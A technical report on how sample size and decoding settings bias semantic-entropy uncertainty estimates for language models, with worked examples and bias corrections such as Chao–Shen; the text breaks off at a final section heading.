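# How decoding settings and sample size affect sampling-based uncertainty estimates for language models

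## What is measured when a model is asked the same question several times?

Sampling-based uncertainty estimation methods help judge how far to rely on a language model's answer. They ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. The more the answers differ, the higher the estimated uncertainty. Developers use this estimate to decide when a system should decline to answer, ask for clarification or use more computation. The methods need no labelled examples, and some need only the model's text, so they also work on models available only through a company's interface.

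Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, G12D, even though the instructions are identical. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary because they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asking the question repeatedly exposes these errors, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

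In this report, "uncertainty" means the spread of possible answers to a question. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) use the word this way in *Generating with Confidence*, and keep "confidence" for a judgement about one particular answer. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) also treat uncertainty as spread in their survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, and point out that it has no ground truth. Because there is no correct value to compare an uncertainty score with, researchers test how well the score predicts something they can check, which in most studies is whether the model's answer is right.

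### From token scores to whole answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it.

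Temperature, written T, enters in the softmax. Every raw score z is divided by T before it becomes a probability:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 2 the distribution is flatter, at about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At T = 0.5 it is sharper, with a probability of 0.87 for the first token. At T = 0.1 that probability exceeds 0.9999, so sampling is close to greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

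Many systems also truncate the distribution by discarding unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number it keeps varies from step to step. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, the first two tokens of the example have a combined probability of 0.91. Top-p sampling therefore discards the third and rescales the first two to 0.73 and 0.27 so that they sum to 1. A maximum length cuts off longer answers.

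The main decoding settings are temperature, top-p, top-k and maximum length. Together with the model and the exact wording of the question, they determine a probability distribution over complete answers, and each answer the model gives is one draw from it. Changing the temperature changes this distribution even though the model stays the same.

### From answers to an entropy

The usual measure of spread is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution:

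H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is in nats. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, which is 0.69 nats for two outcomes and 1.61 for five.

The simplest way to apply entropy is to treat each distinct string of text as an outcome. The result, called predictive entropy, is flawed because a model can word one answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the capital of France as an example. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" with the same probability, the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although the model now says Paris 90% of the time. Combining the two wordings of Paris gives probabilities of 0.9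 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues called this entropy over meanings semantic entropy.

Their method has three steps. First, a program draws n answers from the model, varying only the random seed.

Next, the program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same class if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A second model judges entailment in the context of the question, since the word "Paris" entails nothing on its own. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing class and opens a new class if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained to judge entailment, and checked it against hand labels for 300 samples from each of two question sets. Its judgements matched the labels in about 93% and 95% of cases. Some failures are matters of judgement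 more than of logic. For a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service, the program of Farquhar and colleagues put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into different classes and so reported uncertainty where a reader would probably see none.

The last step computes the entropy over the classes, and here the method splits into two versions. Discrete semantic entropy uses only the share of sampled answers in each class. If nᵢ of the n answers fall into class i, then

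discrete semantic entropy = −Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) ln(nᵢ / n)

This is a black-box method: it needs the text of the answers and nothing else. Farquhar and colleagues introduced it because GPT-4 did not expose its output probabilities at the time. The white-box version uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled answers. It adds them up within each class and divides by the total, so that the class weights sum to 1:

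P(Cᵢ) = (sum of P(s) over sampled answers s in class i) ÷ (sum of P(s) over all sampled answers)

white-box semantic entropy = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ)

In practice, Farquhar and colleagues replace the log-probability of an answer with its average per token. The probability of a text shrinks exponentially with its length, so without this correction long answers would influence the result just by being long. They concede that this length normalisation has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

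### The quantity and its estimate

At T = 1, a model's answers to a question might fall into five meaning classes with probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy of this distribution, 1.16 nats, is the target quantity, the true value to be estimated. It depends on the model, the question and the decoding settings, but not on which answers are drawn or how many.

Suppose we draw ten answers, and seven fall into the first class, two into the second and one into the third. The class shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the discrete semantic entropy is 0.80 nats. Another ten answers could split differently and give a different entropy. The formula that turns a sample into a number is called an estimator. The one used here is the plug-in estimator, which treats observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. The two classes that never appeared have a total probability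 of 0.10, called the missing mass of the sample. The remaining 0.90 is the sample coverage. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) describes the missing mass as the chance that the next observation belongs to a class not yet seen.

The estimate of 0.80 is below the target of 1.16. Samples of this size give estimates that are too low on average, because unseen classes contribute nothing to the sum. An estimator's bias is the difference between its average over many repeated samples and the target. The estimate from any single sample can still be too high or too low.

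With a real model, the class probabilities are unknown, and so is the target. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) instead compared small-sample estimates with the white-box semantic entropy of 100 answers. This is a reasonable stand-in for the target, but it is also an estimate.

Several other measures use the same set of answers. One is the number of meaning classes. Another is the share of answers in the largest class, which falls as uncertainty rises. Some researchers also divide the discrete semantic entropy by ln n, its maximum for n answers. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), a study of when to pass a question on to another model, does this to put scores from different sample sizes on the same scale from 0 to 1.

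| Measure | From the ten answers | From the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, discrete version | 0.80 nats | 1.16 nats |
| The same, divided by ln 10 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Number of meaning classes | 3 | 5 |
| Share of the most common answer | 0.70 | 0.60 |

All four rows understate the model's uncertainty. The example doesn't include enough information to calculate the white-box version. If each meaning had only one wording, and the sum included each wording once, that version would give 0.85 for the same ten answers.

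Semantic entropy is never higher than the predictive entropy over strings for the same distribution, because merging outcomes cannot add entropy. Graph-based scores avoid a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers share a meaning. Lin and colleagues treat each answer as a node in a network and weight the links by a second model's score for how strongly one answer entails another. They then compute a continuous version of the number of meaning classes from the eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that describes the network. If the question is which city had Zeus as its patron, "Greece" can then count as partly the same answer as "Olympia".

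### The usual recipe, and how researchers grade a score

To test whether an uncertainty score predicts errors, researchers need both the score and an answer to grade. They commonly get the two from separate draws at different temperatures. Farquhar and colleagues computed semantic entropy from ten answers drawn at T = 1, with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50. They drew one more answer at T = 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best answer, and had GPT-4 mark it right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.

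Later papers still use this setup. McCabe and colleagues used the same two temperatures and called ten a "typical" sample size. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) drew ten answers at T = 1 with top-k at 50 and one at T = 0.1, with a limit of 50 new tokens. *LProp* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act over many steps, also takes ten samples for each of its sampling-based baselines. Other settings are fairly common, though. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used five answers at T = 0.7 with top-p at 0.9 and also called the result semantic entropy.

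In this recipe, the score describes the distribution of answers at T = 1, while the marked answer comes from the much sharper distribution at T = 0.1. The test therefore shows whether spread at T = 1 predicts error at T = 0.1. That may be useful to know, but the test doesn't measure how uncertain the model is at the temperature its users run.

Most studies report the outcome as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If two wrong answers have scores of 1.1 and 0.3, and two right ones have 0.8 and 0, the wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every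 score or subtracting 0.2 from each leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Calibration is separate from ranking. Stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches the observed rate of correct answers, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. An entropy in nats must be converted into a probability before its calibration can be measured, and a score that ranks answers well may convert badly. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports both properties for a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. On one benchmark, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.769, but its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 45 percentage points. A related measure, semantic density, ranked the answers almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.760 and a calibration error of 37 points. An AUROC therefore doesn't show how likely an error is at a particular score, such as 0.80.

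A good AUROC on one set of questions also does not carry over to another where the errors have a different cause. *The Confidence Manifold* applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and obtained an AUROC of only 0.58. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. The model gave many of its wrong answers consistently, and ten identical answers have a semantic entropy of zero even when they are wrong.

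### The founding papers

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 with experiments on openly available OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters. In their main test, they sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. The answer they marked for correctness came from beam search, which follows several likely continuations in parallel. The use of a low-temperature answer for this purpose came later. They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped sufficiently with the reference.

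With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.828, against 0.802 for length-normalised predictive entropy. Counting the meaning classes did nearly as well, at 0.79. The model's answers fell into an average of 3.89 classes for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. On CoQA, which gives the model a supporting passage, the count did much worse than semantic entropy, at 0.66 against 0.77.

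The 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues appeared in *Nature* and brought the method to a wider audience. It covered six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five question sets ranging from trivia to biomedicine and school arithmetic. Each question set contributed 400 test questions, and the models answered in full sentences. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy. The rivals were:

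- predictive entropy with length normalisation, at 0.691;
- P(True), at 0.698, which shows the model its own sampled answers and takes the probability it assigns to a proposed answer being true;
- embedding regression, at 0.687, a classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict whether it will answer correctly.

The advantage over predictive entropy was about 0.10 in the 2024 paper, compared with less than 0.03 on TriviaQA in the 2023 paper. This is probably partly because full sentences can be reworded in more ways than short phrases, but the papers differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, including the estimator they use. The 2023 formula averages the negative log-probabilities of the classes found, giving each class equal weight, while the 2024 formula weights each class by its probability. On the running example, again with one wording per meaning, the 2023 formula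 gives 1.47 nats and the 2024 formula gives 0.85.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, the Oxford research group behind both papers, reports that the new weighting gave much better results. It also reports that bugs in the handling of tokens had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been. According to the post, about five answers are plenty, half the number that the paper used.

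The models in both papers are now old, but semantic entropy is still a standard baseline. Raveendran and colleagues tested it in November 2026 alongside five other established measures and their own variant, which groups answers by the distance between their embeddings. In their ten tests with Falcon-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B, the discrete version's AUROC was always within 0.013 of the white-box version's. Semantic entropy's advantage over predictive entropy was less consistent. With Falcon, semantic entropy scored 0.831 against 0.655 for predictive entropy on biomedical questions, but 0.698 against 0.732 on arithmetic problems.

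## Why does a small sample make a model look more certain than it is?

Suppose a model gives two answers to a question equally often. The true entropy is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two answers. Ten draws split five to five only 25% of the time, and every other split has a lower entropy. The entropy estimated from ten draws is therefore never too high for this question, and it averages 0.640 nats over many such samples. Grassberger (2021) explains in *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* that, in general, chance fluctuations in the counts tend to make a distribution look less uniform than it is, which lowers the estimate.

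For most other distributions a single estimate can fall on either side of the target, so the general claim concerns the average. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, set out a short proof:

1. Entropy is a sum with one term for each class, f(p) = −p ln p, where p is the probability of the class.
2. The observed share of a class, q, is right on average. Over many samples, a class with probability 0.1 makes up 10% of the answers.
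3. The function f is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its curve lies below the curve. For such functions, Jensen's inequality holds: the average of f(q) is at most f(average of q), which here is f(p).
4. Each term of the plug-in estimate is therefore too low on average, or at best right, and so is the sum.

Two samples of ten answers illustrate the inequality. Suppose the two possible answers have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.325 nats. One sample contains no rare answers and the other contains two, so the rare answer's average share is 0.1, equal to its true probability. The entropy estimates are 0 and 0.500 nats, and their average of 0.250 is below the true entropy.

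The average estimate equals the true entropy only if the model always gives the same answer. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) proves that the average is too low in every other case, and that the gap shrinks with each additional draw.

### A question with two answers

For the same nine-to-one question, the number of rare answers in n draws follows the binomial distribution. We can use it to calculate the probability of every possible estimate, and so how far off a small sample can be.

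| Rare answers drawn | Estimate, n = 10 | Share of samples | Estimate, n = 5 | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34.9% | 0 | 59.0% |
| 1 | 0.325 | 38.7% | 0.500 | 32.8% |
| 2 | 0.500 | 19.4% | 0.673 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 0.611 | 5.7% | 0.673 | 0.8% |
| 4 or more | about 0.68 | 1.3% | 0.500 or 0 | under 0.1% |

Weighting each estimate by its probability gives an average of 0.267 nats at n = 10 and 0.219 nats at n = 5. These are 18% and 33% below the true value of 0.325 nats.

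The most common failure at n = 5 is an uncertainty estimate of exactly zero, which occurs when all the sampled answers agree. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, all the answers agree in 59% of samples of five and 35% of samples of ten. In general, the probability of such a false zero is the sum of pⁿ over the answer classes, where p is the probability of each class and n is the number of draws. A user needs 29 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing an alternative answer with probability 0.1 at least once, and 59 draws if its probability is 0.05.

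Five draws also cannot produce an estimate near the true entropy here. The smallest nonzero entropy that five answers can give is 0.500, from a four-to-one split, so every sample of five gives an estimate of either zero or at least 1.5 times the true value. The average of 0.219 combines these zeros and overestimates.

### The size of the bias

A formula for the approximate bias comes from splitting the plug-in estimate into two parts. With true probabilities pᵢ and observed shares qᵢ,

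estimate = −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ − Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The first sum averages out to the true entropy, because each qᵢ is right on average. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the observed shares are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The bias is therefore minus the average divergence. When the observed shares are close to the true ones, the divergence is approximately

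½ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

The average of (qᵢ − pᵢ)² is the variance of a share, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Each class thus contributes (1 − pᵢ)/(2n). Adding this up over K classes, whose probabilities sum to 1, gives

bias ≈ −(K − 1) / (2n)

For two classes, the formula predicts a shortfall of 0.050 nats at n = 10 and 0.100 nats at n = 5. The exact shortfalls for the nine-to-one question are 0.0585 and 0.106 nats.

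The psychologist George Miller published this result in 1955. Basharin (1959) then computed the mean and variance of the estimate in *On a Statistical Estimate for the Entropy of a Sequence*. Basharin showed that the estimate is biased but consistent (it approaches the true entropy as the sample grows), and that its errors are approximately normally distributed in large samples.

These are results about large samples, and Paninski makes the condition explicit. The formula becomes exact in the limit only if n times the probability of the rarest class grows without bound. In practice, even the rarest class should appear many times. Chen, Grabchak and colleagues (2018), in *Normal Laws for Two Entropy Estimators on Infinite Alphabets*, give the next term of the expansion, which shows why rare classes matter:

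(1 − Σ 1/pᵢ) / (12n²)

A class with probability 0.001 adds 1,000 to the sum inside the brackets. For the nine-to-one question at n = 10, including the bracketed term brings the predicted shortfall to 0.0584, which is almost exactly right. At n = 5 it makes the prediction worse, at 0.134 against a true 0.106, so the expansion is already unreliable at that sample size even with only two classes.

The formula becomes very inaccurate once the number of possible answers, K, is close to or above the number of draws, n. With fifty equally likely answers and ten draws, it predicts a shortfall of 2.45 nats, but the actual shortfall is 1.73. When the probabilities are unequal, the predicted shortfall can even exceed the true entropy, which is impossible. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and a hundred others with probability 0.001 each, the formula predicts a shortfall of 5 nats at n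 = 10, although the true entropy is only 0.79. This happens because each additional possible answer adds 0.05 nats to the predicted shortfall at that sample size, while a very rare answer adds almost nothing to the entropy.

Paninski also proves that the average shortfall is at most ln(1 + (K − 1)/n) at every sample size. For the fifty equally likely answers, this bound is 1.77 nats, close to the actual shortfall of 1.73. Both expressions require K, the number of different answers the model might give, which is unknown for an open question. Paninski shows that if the number of classes grows in proportion to the number of draws, the bias does not vanish as the number of draws increases.

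### Missing mass and the ceiling

Part of the bias comes from classes that the sample missed. The average missing mass has a simple formula, which McCabe and Huang use as the starting point for their own estimator. A class with probability p is absent from n independent draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

average missing mass = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

In the earlier example with probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the classes that are never drawn have an expected total probability of 0.21 at n = 5, 0.12 at n = 10 and 0.05 at n = 20. When there are more classes than draws, the sample always misses some classes.

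Missing mass lowers the entropy estimate by more than its size suggests, because the curve −p ln p is very steep near zero. In the sample of seven, two and one from that example, the two unseen classes had 10% of the probability but 26% of the entropy. They account for 0.30 of the 0.36 nat shortfall in the estimate. The other 0.06 came from the largest class, which appeared seven times instead of the expected six.

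Bastos and Montalvão (2025) show the same effect on a larger scale in *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation*. They drew 1,000 times from a distribution over 1,000 outcomes, and only 141 different outcomes appeared. The other 859 had a total probability of 4.67%, but they caused most of the shortfall in the entropy estimate.

The amount of missing entropy depends on both the total probability of the unseen answers and how that probability is divided among them. A single unseen answer with probability 0.05 contributes 0.15 nats, while a hundred equally likely unseen answers with the same total probability contribute 0.38 nats.

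The bias remains even when the sample includes every class. With two equally likely answers, ten draws miss one of them only 0.2% of the time, but the average entropy estimate is still 0.05 nats too low. Nearly all of that error comes from samples that contain both answers in unequal numbers.

The sample size also caps the entropy estimate at ln n, which it reaches only when all n answers differ. The cap is 1.61 nats for five answers and 2.30 for ten, whatever the model's true uncertainty, and each doubling of the sample raises it by 0.69. A question with fifty equally likely answers has a true entropy of 3.91 nats, so the estimate needs at least fifty draws to reach that value.

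*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* divides the estimate by ln n, which gives every sample size the same maximum but does not make scores comparable across sample sizes. For the five-class example, the average normalised score is 0.48 with five answers and 0.41 with ten. It falls towards zero as n grows, because the entropy estimate levels off at 1.16 while ln n keeps rising. After normalisation, a small sample makes the model look more uncertain than a large one does, which is the reverse of the original problem.

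### The bias differs between questions

A bias of the same size on every question would do little harm to comparisons, since subtracting a constant leaves the ranking unchanged. The actual bias depends on how the model's answers to each question are distributed. Paninski's exact formula for the average estimate gives these values, in nats:

| Answer probabilities | True entropy | Average, n = 10 | Average, n = 5 | Shortfall, n = 10 | (K − 1)/(2n), n = 10 |
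|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certain answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.577 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.158 | 0.939 | 0.767 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Ten equally likely | 2.303 | 1.769 | 1.349 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Fifty equally likely | 3.912 | 2.182 | 1.555 | 1.73 | 2.45 |

The shortfall is zero for questions with no uncertainty and very large for highly uncertain ones. Small samples therefore shrink the differences between questions, especially between the most uncertain. For example, the true entropies of the questions with ten and fifty equally likely answers differ by 1.61 nats, but their average estimates differ by 0.41 with ten draws and 0.21 with five.

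The bias can even reverse which of two questions appears more uncertain. Suppose that for the first question, a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and a hundred others with probability 0.001 each, and for the second, it gives two equally likely answers. The entropy is 0.79 for the first question and 0.69 for the second, but the average estimate from ten draws is 0.32 for the first and 0.64 for the second. The first distribution is deliberately extreme, but a model could plausibly have one very likely answer and many rare ones.

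Subtracting one entropy estimate from another does not cancel their downward bias. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, is often computed as the entropy of one variable minus its entropy once the other is known. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains that the second entropy is estimated from smaller groups of observations, so its downward bias is larger and the difference is too high.

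Arora and colleagues found this bias in linguistics when they repeated an earlier study of the link between the grammatical gender of nouns and the adjectives that describe them. Replacing the plug-in estimator with a less biased one nearly halved the measured association, which for Italian fell from 20.0% to 11.4% of the maximum possible. The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages, so the bias had exaggerated a real association.

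### Bias and variance

Besides its bias, an estimate has a variance, which measures how much it changes from one sample to the next. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance.

Either bias or random variation can account for most of the error, depending on how many questions are averaged. For the nine-to-one question with ten draws, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.214 nats and a bias of −0.059 nats. Squared bias makes up only 7% of the average squared error, so random variation matters more for this one question. If a test set contained 400 questions like this one, the standard deviation of the average estimate would fall to 0.011 nats, but the bias would still be −0.059. Reducing the plug-in estimator's bias requires more answers per question.

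Paninski illustrates the opposite case with 500 equally likely outcomes, whose true entropy is 6.21 nats. In 91% of samples of ten, all ten outcomes differ, and the estimate is 2.30 nats. A researcher who repeated the sampling would get nearly the same number each time and might take that as a sign of accuracy, although the estimate is almost 4 nats too low. Paninski warns that standard confidence intervals can drastically understate the error because they reflect the variation between samples but miss the bias.

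The two components also shrink at different rates. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) analyses the plug-in estimator's squared error for the least favourable distribution over K classes. When n is at least comparable to K, this worst-case error is proportional to

(K/n)² + (ln K)²/n

The first term comes from bias and the second from variance. Doubling the number of draws, n, cuts the bias term to a quarter and the variance term to half. When n is smaller than K, the worst-case error stays above a fixed level.

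### No estimator is unbiased for every distribution

The bias follows from the shape of the entropy function, and Paninski proves that no formula can remove it completely for every distribution. With the sample size n fixed, there is a finite list of possible samples, and the probability of each is a product of n class probabilities. The average of any estimator is its value on each sample multiplied by that sample's probability, summed over the list, so it is a polynomial in the class probabilities. Entropy contains logarithms and is not a polynomial, so the two cannot be equal for every distribution.

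The proof assumes that the number of draws is fixed in advance, that the draws are independent, and that one formula must work for all distributions. Dropping the first assumption makes unbiased estimation possible. *Unbiased Estimators for Entropy and Class Number* (Montgomery-Smith and Schürmann, 2014) gives a method in which one answer is drawn first, and drawing continues until another answer of the same class appears. If that takes k further draws, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1), or zero if k is 1. The average of this estimate is exactly the entropy.

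A single estimate from this rule is not useful in practice. On the nine-to-one question, the rule returns zero 82% of the time, and its average is correct only because the other estimates are much too high. The number of draws it may need also has no upper limit.

Grassberger presents estimators that are unbiased for a special choice of parameters. This is compatible with Paninski's proof, because the right parameters depend on the true probabilities, which the user doesn't know. The user can make the bias very small without that knowledge, but Grassberger notes that the estimators then have very large statistical errors.

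Paninski also shows that an estimator whose values stay between 0 and the maximum possible entropy, ln K, will be too low on average for some models unless it returns ln K for every possible sample. When all K classes are equally likely, the true entropy is ln K, and the estimates can average ln K only if they all equal ln K. Such an estimator would also return ln K for a model that always gives the same answer.

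### Token probabilities do not remove the bias

The white-box version of semantic entropy avoids some of the errors caused by counting because it uses the model's own probabilities. However, it divides them by the total probability of the sampled answers. Classes that did not appear get a weight of zero, and the weights of the others are scaled up to sum to one.

If all the sampled answers mean the same thing, they form one class with a weight of 1, and the entropy is zero whatever probabilities the model assigned. False zeros are therefore as common as in the discrete version. The maximum entropy is also the same, because n answers can form at most n classes.

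On the nine-to-one question, the white-box version has a larger bias than the discrete version. If each meaning has only one wording and the program counts each wording once, the estimate equals the true value of 0.325 nats when both answers appear and zero otherwise. It averages 0.212 at n = 10 and 0.133 at n = 5, compared with 0.267 and 0.219 for the discrete version. The discrete version overestimates when a sample contains too many rare answers, which partly offsets the zeros, but the white-box version never overestimates here. At n = 10, its root-mean-square error is still smaller, 0.19 nats against 0.22, because it is exactly right in 65% of samples.

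If the program instead adds an answer's probability every time that answer is drawn, common answers count twice, once through their frequency and again through their probability. Suppose it draws an answer with probability 0.9 nine times and an answer with probability 0.1 once. The class totals are 8.1 and 0.1, and the estimate is 0.07 nats, even though the sample matches the true proportions exactly.

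Dividing the weights by their sum also discards information about how much the sample missed. If the distinct answers in a sample have a total probability of 0.9, before any correction for length, then the answers it missed have a total probability of at most 0.1. After the division, a sample that covers 90% of the model's probability looks just as complete as one that covers 30%.

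## How large is the shortfall in practice, and can it be corrected?

Calculations on invented distributions show that small samples understate uncertainty on average, but they don't show how large the error is for real models. McCabe and colleagues measured it on four question sets, using five openly available models with about 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 contain general-knowledge questions with one right answer each. BioASQ contains biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers. POTATO has 131 questions that ask for any one of several right answers, such as a piece of music by Beethoven.

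McCabe and colleagues sampled answers from each model at T = 1 without top-p or top-k truncation. They computed the discrete semantic entropy of samples of 5 to 100 answers and divided it by the white-box semantic entropy of 100 answers, which they used as a stand-in for the true value. At the usual sample sizes the ratio was below 1 on average, and it rose towards 1 as the sample grew. The white-box version, which uses token probabilities, fell short by almost the same amount as the discrete one at each sample size.

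They also report the mean squared error for samples of ten, which the table averages over the five models. The plug-in column is for ordinary discrete semantic entropy, and the other two are for corrections explained below.

| Question set | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

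For Gemma-2 on BioASQ, the squared errors are 1.64, 0.96 and 0.78, so the typical errors (their square roots) are 1.28, 0.98 and 0.88 nats. Ten answers can score at most 2.30 nats. Most of the plug-in error must be bias, since random variation in an estimate from ten answers is usually much smaller (about 0.3 nats in the earlier five-class example).

The plug-in error also varies widely, from 0.09 for Gemma-3 on HotpotQA to 2.04 for Mistral on BioASQ, so no single correction factor could make scores from ten answers accurate.

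These figures probably understate the shortfall, because the 100-answer reference estimate is also biased downward. For a question with fifty equally likely answers, a plug-in estimate from 100 draws is still about a quarter of a nat too low. McCabe and colleagues defend the reference by showing that each further batch of ten answers adds little information well before the hundredth answer. This suggests that the reference captures the common answers, but it could still miss a long tail of rare ones, which would also add little per batch. The ten-answer estimate also appears to use the first ten of the same hundred answers, which would make the two estimates agree more closely than if the samples were independent.

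Errors in grouping can instead raise the uncertainty estimate by splitting one answer into several classes. McCabe and colleagues took the classes as given, so their corrections address only sampling error.

### Corrections that use the class counts

The oldest correction, Miller–Madow, adds back the approximate bias (K − 1)/(2n). The true number of classes K is unknown, so the formula uses k, the number of classes in the sample:

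Miller–Madow estimate = plug-in estimate + (k − 1) / (2n)

In the earlier example, ten answers split seven, two and one, and the plug-in estimate was 0.80 nats. With three classes, the correction adds 2/20 and gives 0.90, which is still below the true value of 1.16.

Averaged over all possible samples of ten from that distribution, the Miller–Madow correction roughly halves the shortfall, from 0.22 to 0.10 nats. It does much worse when most classes are missing from the sample. With fifty equally likely classes, it recovers only 0.41 of the missing 1.73 nats, because ten draws contain at most ten of them.

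A better correction needs an estimate of what the sample missed. The statistician I. J. Good published one in 1953, now known as the Good–Turing estimator. If f₁ is the number of classes that appear exactly once, then

estimated missing mass = f₁ / n

To see why, suppose we set aside one of the n answers. Its class is missing from the other n − 1 answers exactly when that class appears once in the whole sample. The share of answers for which this happens, f₁/n, estimates how often a new answer belongs to a new class. McCabe and Huang point out that this estimate is unbiased for a sample of n − 1 answers rather than n.

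Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen built an entropy estimator on this idea in 2003 to measure the diversity of species. On the seven, two and one sample it works as follows:

1. One class appears once, so the estimated missing mass is 0.10 and the estimated coverage is 0.90.
2. Multiplying the observed shares by the coverage gives 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09, which leaves 0.10 for the unseen classes.
3. The entropy term −p ln p is then 0.291, 0.309 and 0.217 for the three classes.
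4. Each term is divided by 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a class with that probability appears in the sample at all. These chances are almost 1, 0.86 and 0.61, so the terms become 0.291, 0.358 and 0.355.

The sum is 1.00 nats. The division in the last step gives more weight to rare classes that appear in the sample, to compensate for similar classes that don't. A class with probability 0.09 appears in only 61% of samples of ten, so its term is multiplied by about 1.6.

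In this sample, the Good–Turing estimate happens to equal the true missing mass, but the Chao–Shen estimate is still 0.15 nats too low because the amount of missing probability doesn't determine how many classes share it.

The hybrid estimator of McCabe and colleagues is meant to improve on this by estimating the number of classes. Dividing the three observed classes by the Good–Turing coverage of 0.90 gives 3.3, but the true number is five. The result is too low because a sample usually covers a larger share of the probability than of the classes. Here it covers 90% of the probability but only three of the five classes.

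The hybrid therefore also computes the continuous class count of Lin and colleagues, which uses the entailment scores between answers, and keeps the larger of the two counts. It then replaces the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula with k divided by the larger count. For our sample, the hybrid would equal Chao–Shen, at 1.00, if the continuous count were 3.3 or less, and would rise to 1.05 if it were 4.

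The hybrid estimator had the lowest squared error for all 20 combinations of model and question set, and its error was on average about half that of the plug-in estimator. The Chao–Shen estimator reduced the error by about a third.

The hybrid did overshoot the reference on average for Gemma-3 on POTATO, and McCabe and colleagues traced this to three questions. In each, the hundred answers contained only two classes and had an entropy below 0.05 nats, but the rare class appeared among the first ten. For example, if two answers have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, the entropy is 0.056 nats. If the rare answer appears once in the first ten, the plug-in estimate is 0.325 nats, almost six times too high. Chao–Shen raises the estimate to 0.526 nats because a class seen only once increases its correction for unseen classes.

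### Where the corrections break

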